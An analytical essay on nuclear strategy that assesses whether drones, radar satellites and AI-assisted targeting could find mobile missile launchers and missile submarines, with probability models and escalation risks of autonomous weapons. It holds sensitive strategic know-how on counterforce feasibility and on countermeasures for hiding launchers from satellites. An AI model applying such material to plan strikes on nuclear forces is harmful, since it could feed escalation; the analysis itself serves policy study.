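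Opponents can attack the software as well. Horowitz and colleagues note that false data can make an image-recognition network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that tampering with the training data can build in errors from the start. A state planning a strike may not discover such weaknesses in time, because the defender can keep some disguises and decoys out of peacetime exercises, so that the software first encounters them during the strike.

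Fetter and Sankaran add that an attacker might learn and adapt during a long conventional war. This matters a great deal in A's campaign because B carries its conventional and nuclear missiles on the same type of vehicle. Every conventional launcher that A's drones find gives A's engineers another example of how B hides its nuclear ones. After a month of hunting conventional launchers, A might be much better at finding nuclear launchers, even if it had never looked for them.

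The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 gives some idea of what faster targeting can achieve. They used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In June, President Trump said that Iran had 22 per cent of its missile arsenal left, according to *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Yet *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reported that Iran was still attacking with ballistic missiles and drones in late July. Its strikes on American forces in the region were continuing in November.

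The 22 per cent figure comes from the attacker. It counts missiles rather than launchers, and Iran must have fired some of the missing ones. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, and the targets included much besides its missiles. Even so, two of the world's best-equipped air forces had months and the latest software, and Iran could still fire missiles afterwards. In a war against a nuclear-armed state, a surviving force of that size could destroy cities.

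### Why some analysts think launchers are increasingly exposed

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Its argument about mobile launchers relies on the growth in sensors since 1991. The United States now has better radar satellites, long-endurance drones and unattended ground sensors. It can watch for longer, collect more kinds of signal and pass the results to commanders faster. But Lieber and Press's summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, concedes that finding concealed mobile forces "remains a major challenge". They describe a trend and do not say that launchers are already easy to find.

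Their detailed evidence comes from North Korea, where they mapped how much of the road network various sensors could watch. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that a footnote in the article warns against applying the results directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China, and thinks readers could overestimate how exposed launchers are. The restriction matters because North Korea is small and aircraft can observe it from off either coast, while a launcher in central Russia may be thousands of kilometres from the nearest foreign aircraft.

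Long and Green (2014), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, use historical evidence to argue that launchers could be found by means other than satellite pictures. A Soviet SS-25 missile and its vehicle together weighed more than 100 tonnes, so they could use only certain roads. The launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle with a field kitchen, and at least one escort, and their crews had to talk to one another by radio. A satellite could locate a transmission only to within several kilometres. But an eavesdropper who could read the messages might learn that "Location XYZ" meant a particular clearing, and would then know exactly where to look the next time a crew reported from there.

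An American presidential directive of July 1985 ordered an urgent programme for attacking mobile targets. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force. The Pentagon also began developing a stealthy high-altitude drone to watch launchers continuously from inside Soviet airspace. It cancelled the drone when the Cold War ended, but later built a successor, the RQ-170, which flew undetected over Pakistan and Iran before one crashed in Iran in 2011.

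How well the Cold War programme worked is much less clear, because most of its records remain secret, including two pages on mobile missiles that censors blacked out of the agency's history. Long and Green have to rely on hints, such as a Russian officer's reference to Western press reports that American satellites had located rail-mobile missiles by their radio traffic. They find "at least some success" and take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time. They also stress that this kind of knowledge takes years of watching to build. A country that starts studying an opponent's launchers only when a crisis begins will probably be too late.

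Long and Green also argue that the failed hunt for Scuds is a poor guide to how well a hunt for nuclear launchers would go. American planners had not studied the Iraqi force beforehand or located its hiding places. Scud crews avoided radio and used landlines and couriers, which would be a slow and fragile way to control nuclear weapons. Scuds are smaller than intercontinental missiles, and pilots took few risks to find them because the missiles threatened allies rather than the American homeland. These are good reasons to expect better results against a nuclear force that the attacker has studied for years.

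Their remaining reason for discounting the 1991 record does not apply to a conventional campaign. They point out that nobody used nuclear missiles against the Scuds, and that knowing a target's position only roughly is much less of a problem for a fast nuclear weapon than for a slower aircraft with ordinary bombs. A's drones carry ordinary explosives, so A would face the same problem as the pilots of 1991. The drones can stay in the air longer than those pilots could and may have better sensors, but the 1991 record is still harder to dismiss for a campaign like A's than for a nuclear strike.

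### How launchers could escape radar satellites

Li examined a radar system that the United States was then planning, with 21 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres. The system was meant to track launchers between hiding places, because moving would not protect a launcher that A could follow to its new location. Li assumed that Chinese crews would move their launchers in peacetime and in cloudy weather, when only radar could observe them, and calculated how often the radar would lose track of them.

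Roadside obstacles are the simplest problem for the radar. Suppose a launcher drives three metres from a row of three-storey buildings. A satellite on the far side of the buildings would have a clear view only when it was more than 51 degrees above the horizon, and above 70 degrees the echo from the ground would mask the vehicle's. The satellite would therefore have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the launcher. Its chance would be only slightly better if the road ran beside hills sloping at 45 degrees, and almost zero if trees lined the road. Chinese crews would know roughly where the satellites were, so they could choose which side of the road to use.

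The radar also loses any vehicle moving at a right angle to its beam, because motion in that direction does not change the frequency of the echo. This happens on almost every turn. Li estimated that the radar would lose a launcher travelling at 20 km/h for 36 to 100 seconds, in which time the launcher would cover 200 to 560 metres. The radar might pick it up again on an empty road, but at a busy junction the operators would see several vehicles leave and could not tell which was the launcher.

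Crews could also reduce the launcher's radar echo by covering it with a box whose flat sides reflect the beam away from the satellite. Li calculated that if the box cut the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, from 10 square metres to 2, the United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21 to keep the same coverage. It would need 200 at 0.2 square metres and 2,139 at 0.01, which Li took as the theoretical limit. A working launcher would probably not reach that limit, partly because the driver needs to see out of the front.

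*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the question further with linked computer models. MacDonald designed constellations of radar satellites and simulated each one's search for launchers many times, with random variations, to estimate how well it would detect them. Another model represented the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position, and MacDonald then planned attacks on forces resembling real arsenals. A system that could track launchers needed at least 50 satellites, and more in some conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Several countermeasures that were either cheap or already available defeated it. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable.

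Long and Green object that Li considered only radar satellites and left out intercepted signals, stealthy drones and ground sensors. MacDonald also considered only radar satellites. A truck that slips away from a radar at a junction might still use its radio or drive past a hidden ground sensor. So Li and MacDonald have shown that one important method would fail on its own, but not that launchers are safe. Someone assessing A's campaign should ask what A has apart from satellites and how long it has been watching B. If A has very little else and has been watching for only about a month, Li's pessimism about tracking is probably right.

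### Whether cheap satellites change the price

MacDonald's price of a few hundred billion dollars fits a 2007 estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office, which examined a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking launchers. The system would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and another $33–49 billion to operate for 20 years. According to Fetter and Sankaran, in picture-taking mode it would have covered a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each additional one. Scaling the budget office's total from 21 satellites to 50 gives roughly $160–225 billion.

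Since then radar satellites have become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each, and their best pictures show details as small as 25 centimetres. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that such a satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. Matching one large satellite would therefore take a hundred small ones, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion and save at most about half. The lower price per satellite does not by itself make MacDonald's estimate obsolete.

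If MacDonald's 50 satellites were similar to those in the 2007 study, replacing them would take 5,000 small ones and cost $25–50 billion. Small satellites may also wear out sooner. If we assume they last five years, 20 years of coverage would take four generations and cost $100–200 billion, excluding launch and operating costs. That is somewhat less than MacDonald's figure, but the difference is too small to overturn it.

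Mass production might make large constellations of radar satellites affordable. Each Iridium communication satellite of the late 1990s cost about $50 million to build, whereas SpaceX builds a far more capable Starlink satellite for about $250,000 and had more than 5,800 in orbit by April 2024. If radar satellites fell to $1 million each, 5,000 of them would cost $5 billion, which several governments could afford. Launching an 85-kilogram satellite would add only about $130,000 at recent prices. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. Thousands of satellites would also observe each road from several directions at once, which Li proposed as a remedy for blocked views and blind turns.

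The United States is already funding related systems. A defence blog, *SpaceX Based Eyes for the Kill Chain* (2026), reports that SpaceX won a $4.16 billion contract in May 2026 for Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme, whose sensors include satellites for tracking aircraft in flight. Truck-mounted missile launchers are harder to track than aircraft because they move slowly and their radar echoes are easily lost in the echo from the ground. A constellation built to track aircraft would therefore not necessarily be able to track launchers, although the same industry could build both kinds.

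Some forecasts go much further. Townsend (2021), in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, expected satellites to let observers watch military forces almost in real time, anywhere and in any conditions. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining radar and optical images threatens mobile missiles, because crews must then hide from both kinds of sensor at once. Combining them does defeat some simple tricks, such as an awning that hides a vehicle only from cameras, but crews can still hide a launcher in a tunnel or under a lorry body that looks ordinary to both sensors. Hiding methods also improve. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, so comparing the sensors of 2026 with the hiding methods of 2007 would be a mistake.

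The American military now has the same worry about its own launchers. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) treats whether new US Army and Marine missile launchers can survive Chinese surveillance as an open question, and suggests that interfering with that surveillance may be crucial. These launchers are conventional, but a state with nuclear ones could respond in the same way, by jamming, blinding or destroying the satellites that search for them.

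Cost alone therefore no longer reliably protects mobile missiles, at least against a rich opponent. The countermeasures remain more reliable because most are cheap and several work no matter how many satellites the opponent has.

### How many of B's 48 launchers would survive

Even if A is very good at finding and destroying launchers, it will probably miss at least one of B's 48. If A destroys each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others, B keeps 48(1 − *p*) launchers on average, and the chance that it keeps none is *p*⁴⁸.

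| Chance that A destroys each launcher | Launchers B can expect to keep | Chance that B keeps none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 | about one in a million |
| 0.90 | 4.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 62% |

If A had a 75 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the upper end of the standard the United States set itself against Soviet mobile missiles, B would almost certainly keep a usable force. At 95 per cent, which would be extraordinary for a conventional campaign, at least one launcher would still survive about ten times out of eleven. A would need a success rate of about 99.8 per cent against each launcher to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. If B had only five launchers, 98 per cent would be enough, which is one reason better sensors threaten small arsenals more than large ones.

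The assumption of independence is convenient but probably wrong, because launchers share weaknesses and so do the systems that hunt them. If A has broken the radio code B's crews use, it can find many launchers on the same night. A week of thick cloud, a jammed data link or a new type of decoy could save many launchers at once.

Suppose there is an even chance that B's crews have such a flaw in their procedures, and that A destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 if they do and 0.91 if they do not. The average probability is still 0.95, so B still keeps 2.4 launchers on average. But the chance that B keeps none rises from 9 per cent to about 31 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which the flaw exists. In the extreme case, A has a 95 per cent chance of finding all 48 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of finding none. B again keeps 2.4 launchers on average, but the chance that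 it keeps none is now 95 per cent.

The danger can therefore differ greatly between cases with the same average number of survivors. An analyst who assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' will usually underestimate both the chance that A destroys everything and the chance that it fails badly. Those chances depend on what all the launchers have in common, such as a radio system, a fuel depot or a habit of parking under the same kind of bridge, and on which single failures would stop A's whole search. Each side may be wrong about the odds because it lacks information that the other has. B's officers can investigate their own procedures but may not know that A has broken their code, and A's officers do not know about decoys that B has never shown.

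No published evidence gives a reliable value of *p* for a conventional campaign. Against a large country with working air defences and well-practised crews, 0.75 is probably too high a starting value, since the American planners who aimed for 50 to 75 per cent had nuclear warheads to make up for uncertainty about where the missiles were. Against a small country with few roads, whose air defences have already collapsed, a higher figure would be reasonable. In either case, *p* should be higher if the attacker has had years to study the force, or if the war has gone on long enough for the attacker to learn from its mistakes.

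These figures are also based on A hunting all 48 launchers, but its actual plan exposes only six. If A's drones destroyed those six and nothing else in B's nuclear force, B would keep 94 missiles. It could expect to keep 64 if it lost three quarters of its mobile force.

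## Estimating whether drones could find missile submarines

An attacker that could destroy every silo and mobile launcher would still face the missiles at sea. A missile submarine is nuclear-powered and can fire ballistic missiles from under water at targets thousands of kilometres away. It can stay out for months, and its opponent usually knows only that it is somewhere in a very large area. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that American missile submarines can patrol an area of almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. Governments that have such submarines therefore tend to treat them as the guarantee of a second strike.

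Russian and Chinese missile submarines have much less room to hide than American ones. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that they are also easier to detect than American boats and would have to pass close to American allies to reach the open ocean. They mostly stay in "bastions", seas near home where their own country's aircraft, ships and mines can protect them. Stefanick assumes each country's bastions cover about 3 million square kilometres, a hundredth of the area open to American submarines.

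### From a faint sound to an attack

To sink a missile submarine, an attacker has to detect something, identify it as a missile submarine, work out where it is, track it until a weapon arrives, and attack. Horowitz and colleagues say this can take hours or even days.

Detection relies mainly on sound. Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the listener, but it has become less useful as submarines have become quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, works better against quiet submarines, but a submarine can usually hear the pulse from far beyond the sonar's detection range.

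Classification is difficult because the sea is noisy and submarines are rare. As with the DF-26, reducing misses increases false alarms. A detector makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour during a wide search, so even a tiny error rate produces many false contacts. Tracking software can then join several of these into a plausible path for a submarine that does not exist. According to Stefanick, such software can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms are dense enough.

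Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. To locate a submarine, a listener has to take bearings from several positions or combine its bearings with another listener's. The first listener then has to stay close without being heard, possibly for days.

### What drones could take over

Uncrewed aircraft could collect signals from floating sonar buoys or carry magnetometers, which detect the slight distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. These aircraft are fast, but a bastion's air defences could shoot them down. Uncrewed surface vessels have more power and can communicate by satellite, but radar can detect them. Underwater drones are the hardest to detect, and some can carry torpedoes. Together, these vehicles could in principle carry out every step of the hunt, so the limits are mostly physical.

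Sensor range is the most basic limit. Chinese researchers whom Stefanick cites modelled American sonar in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide near Okinawa. They estimated that a sonar array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a large seabed array at 30 to 63 kilometres. A line across the strait would therefore take 21 to 125 towed arrays, but only two to five seabed arrays. A small drone would probably do worse than the ship, because it cannot tow such a long array. Detection range also varies with ocean conditions. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it modelled.

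Magnetometers have even shorter ranges. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires eight times the sensitivity. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a conventional magnetometer can detect a magnetically quiet missile submarine at a few hundred metres. A quantum sensor might detect one at a few kilometres, and perhaps at 10 at the theoretical limit. Even with a reliable range of 5 kilometres, scanning the whole American patrol area once a day would take 10,000 aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones operating continuously. At any moment, there are about as many airliners in flight as those aircraft, and about as many ships at sea as those drones.

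Radar satellites could search much faster, but only for traces on the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 0.1 to 0.2 metres. A satellite might detect these waves in its highest-resolution mode, but that mode covers so little sea that the operators would already have to know where to look. Its resolution is about ten times worse when it scans large areas. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) at a depth of 100 metres would raise no detectable waves, and a missile submarine on patrol rarely needs to go faster.

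Battery-powered drones must trade speed for endurance. A study from China's Dalian Naval Academy, which Stefanick also cites, modelled a large underwater drone with an improved hydrogen-oxygen power supply. The drone could travel 560 kilometres in about 29 hours at 19 km/h, or 2,780 kilometres in about 12 days at 9.3 km/h. Diesel engines would extend its range but make it easier to hear. A small reactor would need so much soundproofing that the drone would cost almost as much as a crewed submarine.

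Communication may be the hardest limit. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound can carry only a little data a short distance and may alert the submarine. Stefanick considers a relay in which each drone follows the submarine until its battery runs low, then signals another to take over. If a signal carries 10 kilometres, a generous assumption, and the submarine could be anywhere in an area of 10 million square kilometres, about 100,000 drones would have to be in place. Better batteries would not reduce that number much, because it depends on signal range.

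### A search of a million square kilometres

A standard formula from search theory gives the chance that a group of drones will detect a submarine at least once:

P = 1 − exp(−*NvWt*/*A*).

Here *N* is the number of drones, *v* their speed, *W* the width of the strip each one searches, *t* the time and *A* the area. Together the drones sweep *NvWt* square kilometres, but their paths overlap, and the submarine may move into water they have already searched. In each short interval the drones cover a small fraction of the area, and the submarine has to escape detection in every interval. Multiplying its chances of escape in each interval gives the exponential.

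Suppose 100 drones search a million square kilometres at 10 km/h for 24 hours, and each detects any submarine within 2 kilometres on either side, so that *W* is 4 kilometres. They would sweep 96,000 square kilometres, and *P* would be about 9 per cent. A thousand drones would sweep 960,000 square kilometres, almost the whole area, but *P* would be only about 62 per cent. They would need about three days to reach 95 per cent.

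The result depends heavily on *W*. Missile submarines patrol slowly because speed makes them easier to hear. If the submarine went fast enough for the drones to hear it at 40 kilometres, *W* would be 80 kilometres, and 100 drones would have an 85 per cent chance of detecting it in a day.

The formula also assumes no false alarms. If each of the 1,000 drones raised one false alarm a day, the attacker would have to investigate 1,000 false contacts and perhaps one real one.

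Most importantly, P is the chance of detecting a submarine once, which is very different from tracking it continuously. A submarine that passed right beside a drone at 20 km/h would leave the drone's range within 12 minutes. Keeping contact would take a chain of drones in the right places. If each hourly handover worked 95 per cent of the time, the chance of still having contact after a day would be about 29 per cent.

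### Whether the sea will become transparent

Some researchers expect large numbers of sensors to overcome these limits. Cheap drones and satellites would carry many kinds of sensor, and AI would combine signals too weak to mean much separately. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a report from the Australian National University by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, concluded that by the 2050s detection of a missile submarine would be "very likely" without countermeasures and still "likely" with them. The Conversation's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* explains the reasoning. A submarine changes the water's physical, chemical and biological properties, disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and emits some radiation, and scientists are learning to detect all these effects.

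Others expect it sooner. According to Asia Times, the engineer David Stupples thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and some Chinese articles describe a system that would cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the submarines it was seeking.

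In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues argued that cheap drones are small, with weak sensors and limited power, so an attacker would need a great many to watch even a small area and still more to replace those with flat batteries. The attacker would need fewer at narrow straits, but only Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through them to reach their main targets, and China can cover the same targets with mobile missiles on land. The submarines' owner could also jam, deceive or destroy the drones there. If the drones found a submarine, an armed vessel would still have to reach it before they lost it. A disarming strike would require finding and attacking every submarine at nearly the same time, because the first sinking would warn the rest.

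More recent work mostly supports them. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Stefanick goes further, arguing that the new technology will help the submarines' owner more than the hunter. In a bastion, the owner can connect sensors to the shore by cable, recharge drones nearby and train software on years of recordings from the same water. The owner can also search for the intruder while the intruder searches for the submarine. If the owner's sensors find intruders at three times the rate at which intruders find submarines, they will succeed first three times out of four. Decoys are also cheap, since a loudspeaker playing a recording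 of a submarine may be enough. Russia's Surrogat underwater drone can imitate the submarine it accompanies, according to its designers.

Bradbury and colleagues are writing about the 2050s and Stefanick mainly about the next 20 years, so their forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The sharper disagreement is with Stupples over the 2030s. Stefanick expects software for long independent missions to mature slowly, but AI is improving so fast that this forecast could soon be out of date. Still, software cannot detect a sound that has faded completely into the background, and it can do little to make a battery last for months. Combining weak signals also requires several sensors close enough to the submarine at the same time, so a search would still need a large number of them. For a war in the next few years, the sceptics have the better case where quiet submarines use the open ocean, but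 a weaker one for a noisy submarine in a small sea that its opponent has already filled with seabed arrays.

### Drones fielded and tested in 2025 and 2026

China has made the most visible recent advances in underwater drones. Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that China was testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea by autumn 2025. At least one of them had appeared in a military parade in Beijing that September, along with two smaller types. Horowitz compared the new Chinese designs with the largest American underwater drone and an Australian one:

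| Underwater drone | Length | Speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's largest designs | 40 m | 37 km/h (claimed) | 18,500 km |
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km |

If these figures are right, the largest drones have made much progress on the endurance problem that Horowitz and colleagues described in 2019. A drone with a range of 18,500 kilometres could travel for 77 days at 10 km/h. But these drones are more than a third as long as a Chinese attack submarine, so an attacker could not cheaply deploy thousands of them.

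Sensing has also improved somewhat. In April 2025, Chinese researchers published results from a test of a quantum magnetometer mounted on a drone. ThreatBeat's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* reports that Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks in real time during an anti-submarine exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025. China plans to connect seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, and satellites through an AI system that its military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Horowitz judges that this network is still at the research and prototype stage, and thinks AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent because underwater communication is so difficult. Horowitz nevertheless sees the network as a growing threat to American submarines near China, where short distances favour the side that builds it.

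These tests and displays are evidence of long range, a promising sensor and some ability to share data. None of them showed a drone finding an uncooperative missile submarine and following it for days. Navies would have good reason to keep such a success secret, so the lack of a public example does not mean that nobody has managed it.

### Why an unarmed drone can look like an attack

Searching is so slow that a state planning to destroy an opponent's submarines would probably start following them in peacetime. In Stefanick's example, ten American attack submarines search for five missile submarines in a bastion. The assumptions favour the hunters, who know each target's patrol region, detect everything within 10 kilometres and meet no resistance. Even so, they would need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine. After 60 days, they would have only about a 10 per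 cent chance of having found all five. Following each submarine from its port would avoid the need to search.

American submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled being confident that the United States could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet submarines "on very short notice". In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer, James Fanell, told Congress that the navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch.

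A government that discovers a drone following its submarine therefore has reason to fear an attack. The drone has already completed every step except the attack itself, which another vessel could quickly carry out with a torpedo. The submarine's crew probably could not tell whether the drone had a torpedo of its own. Even if they knew it was unarmed, they would not know who was receiving its reports. The government would also have to consider that other drones might be following its other submarines undetected.

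The attacker might see the same drone as ordinary reconnaissance, or might have sent it to look for attack submarines. The attacker's commanders may also be more willing to risk a drone than a crewed submarine, so they may follow more submarines, and more closely. A writer in The Strategist suggests that restraint in deploying anti-submarine forces may have to serve some of the purposes that arms-control treaties once served.

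### Small fleets and State B's submarine

Small fleets, like small forces of launchers, are more exposed than large ones. If a search has a 62 per cent chance of finding a fleet's only submarine at sea, it has only a 9 per cent chance of finding all five submarines of a larger fleet, assuming the same independent chance for each. A hunter can also concentrate all its drones on a single submarine and start the search where it leaves port. Britain and France each have four missile submarines but often only one on patrol. Their submarines are very quiet, though, and a newer nuclear power with one noisy submarine would be much more exposed.

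Suppose State B's one missile submarine patrols a million square kilometres, and State A sends 100 underwater drones there for ten days to find B's attack submarines, which threaten A's ships. With the same speed and sensors as before, the drones have a 62 per cent chance of detecting the missile submarine at least once. If one detection in ten led to a sinking, the probability *u* that the missile submarine survives would be about 0.91, even if A attacked every submarine it could.

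B's leaders might put *u* much lower if the crew reported that a drone was following the submarine. If they counted the submarine as lost but still trusted the silos, the number of missiles they expected to keep would fall from 64 to 52, a loss of less than a fifth. If they already expected nuclear warheads to destroy the silos, one unarmed drone could halve the number of missiles they expected to keep.

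## Judging what autonomy in the weapons adds to the risk

Crewed aircraft could also destroy State B's radars, hit a nuclear launcher by mistake and alarm B's leaders. An analyst can isolate the risk that autonomy adds by keeping State A's target list the same and changing only the weapon.

| | Crewed aircraft | Remotely piloted drones | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on attacks at one time | Aircraft and crews | Operators and data links | Number of drones |
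| Who or what recognises the target | Pilot | Operator watching video | Software |
| After the link fails | Pilot decides | Drone usually cannot attack | Drone may keep attacking |
| What A loses if B shoots one down | Aircraft and perhaps its crew | Machine | Machine |

The last row changes as soon as nobody is on board, even if a person still flies the aircraft from the ground. The other rows change most when software replaces the operator. Much of the reassuring evidence about drones comes from remotely piloted aircraft, so it covers only part of the change.

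### How autonomous the weapons in current wars are

Recent wars offer plenty of evidence about drones and AI-assisted targeting but little about weapons that attack without human approval. In the war with Iran, the Pentagon used AI most notably for intelligence analysis and planning, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). The moderator of *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a June 2026 panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that American forces were also using some new autonomous weapons but did not say how many. In Ukraine, the Maven software has passed dozens of potential Russian targets a day to Ukrainian forces, according to Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), and people then decide whether to fire.

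Outsiders have trouble counting autonomous attacks because autonomy is mostly software. Tom Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) points out that an autonomous drone may look just like a remotely piloted one.

A war between two well-equipped states would probably involve more autonomy. Shugart expects the United States and China to disrupt each other's communications, which would make remote control unreliable. But no such war has happened, so much of the evidence comes from wargames.

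### Simultaneous strikes and hidden payloads

Autonomous drones can all attack at once without an operator for each. Suppose B can replace a destroyed radar within eight hours. If A's pilots destroy eight of B's 24 air-defence radars a day at even intervals, on average fewer than three are out of action at any moment, including fewer than one of the six that cover nuclear forces. If drones destroy all 24 in ten minutes, all six are out of action together for hours. B's leaders could easily think A opened that gap to prepare for an attack on the silos.

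An attacker can achieve something similar without autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, and Ukrainian drones hit several Russian bomber bases on one day in June 2025. An analyst should therefore ask how many targets A can hit in the first hour, whatever weapons it uses. Autonomy matters here if it lets A hit many more in that time.

As with dual-capable aircraft, a rival may be unable to tell whether a drone is carrying a nuclear weapon. Shugart lists a nuclear payload among the things a rival could not readily verify about an uncrewed system. Small drones are less ambiguous, because a drone that can lift only a few kilograms cannot carry a nuclear warhead.

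A large drone might carry a nuclear weapon. In 2018 President Putin described a Russian underwater drone, later named Poseidon, that would carry a very large one. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the drone's existence and readiness are disputed. The United States chose not to develop its B-21 bomber as an uncrewed nuclear aircraft. B's leaders therefore could not assume that a large drone was conventional just because it had no crew, but they would have much less reason to worry that a small one was carrying a nuclear weapon.

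### Mistakes in recognising targets

People also attack the wrong targets. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a targeting mistake in the Iran war killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab. Keating reports that it is unclear whether AI contributed to the Minab strike. Some reports put the error rate of Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies Hamas targets, at about 10 per cent. That rate is a poor guide to how often a drone would mistake a nuclear launcher for a conventional one, because the task and the data are different.

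Software errors are more likely to repeat than human ones, because drones running the same program will tend to make the same mistake, while two pilots may judge the same vehicle differently. Horowitz and colleagues describe automation as brittle and say that systems built on fixed rules often do badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

Software that usually recognised B's nuclear launchers could cut A's chance of destroying at least one from 68 to about 10 per cent, but only if the drones' errors were independent of each other. If a new camouflage net fooled every drone, the chance would return to 68 per cent, and the chance of destroying two or more would rise from less than 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. B's leaders might accept the loss of one nuclear launcher as a mistake, but losing two in one night would look much more like a deliberate attack on B's nuclear forces.

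### Weapons that A cannot recall

A commander who learned of such a mistake would want to stop the remaining attacks. Pilots can obey a radio call and, if the radio fails, can still notice that circumstances have changed. An autonomous drone may continue its attack. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* describes fully autonomous weapons as designed to complete missions where communications are impossible. Their ability to operate without communications makes them useful under jamming but also hard to recall.

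Many missiles cannot be recalled either, but they usually reach their targets within minutes or a few hours. A drone can remain dangerous for as long as it has fuel. Suppose A and B agree to a ceasefire while 30 of A's drones are out of contact. If each has three hours of fuel and a 10 per cent chance per hour of finding and attacking a target, about eight will attack after A has ordered them to stop.

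B's leaders would see A breaking the ceasefire. They might suspect that A had agreed to it to draw B's launchers out of hiding. B's own jamming might have cut the drones' links, but its officers could not tell which drones had lost contact and which were still following orders.

Crews who lose contact with their commanders can be dangerous too. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 could not reach Moscow while American ships were dropping depth charges, and he nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. Comparing autonomous weapons with crewed forces therefore requires judging how both the software and a crew would act. The concern about drones is based mainly on how they are designed to work, since there is no well-documented case of one continuing to attack a nuclear-armed state after an order to stop.

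### Escalation at machine speed

If B also has automated weapons, each side's systems may react to the other's before commanders understand what is happening. Analysts call the extreme case a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 9 per cent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Prices recovered within an hour, but the loss of radars and crews in a flash war could not be undone.

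A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose each shot provokes an average of 1.2 shots in reply. If software replies every 20 seconds, one mistaken shot leads to a round of more than 200 shots after ten minutes. If people take five minutes to approve each reply, only two rounds of replies have occurred by then, and commanders still have time to stop. If each shot provokes only 0.8 shots, the exchange dies out at either speed. Faster reactions are therefore most dangerous when both sides' rules also favour strong replies.

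B's leaders might not yet know who had fired first when they learned that their own weapons had attacked A. By then, they could also have lost much of their air defence. Horowitz warns that fear of such rapid defeat could push states towards launch on warning or delegated launch authority, though he adds that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat. Faster detection, however, could give leaders more time to think.

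The best-known early wargame on this subject appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study of how autonomous systems might affect conventional crises. Human players directed forces that included autonomous systems, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. The study was exploratory and identified this as a plausible danger, but did not estimate its likelihood.

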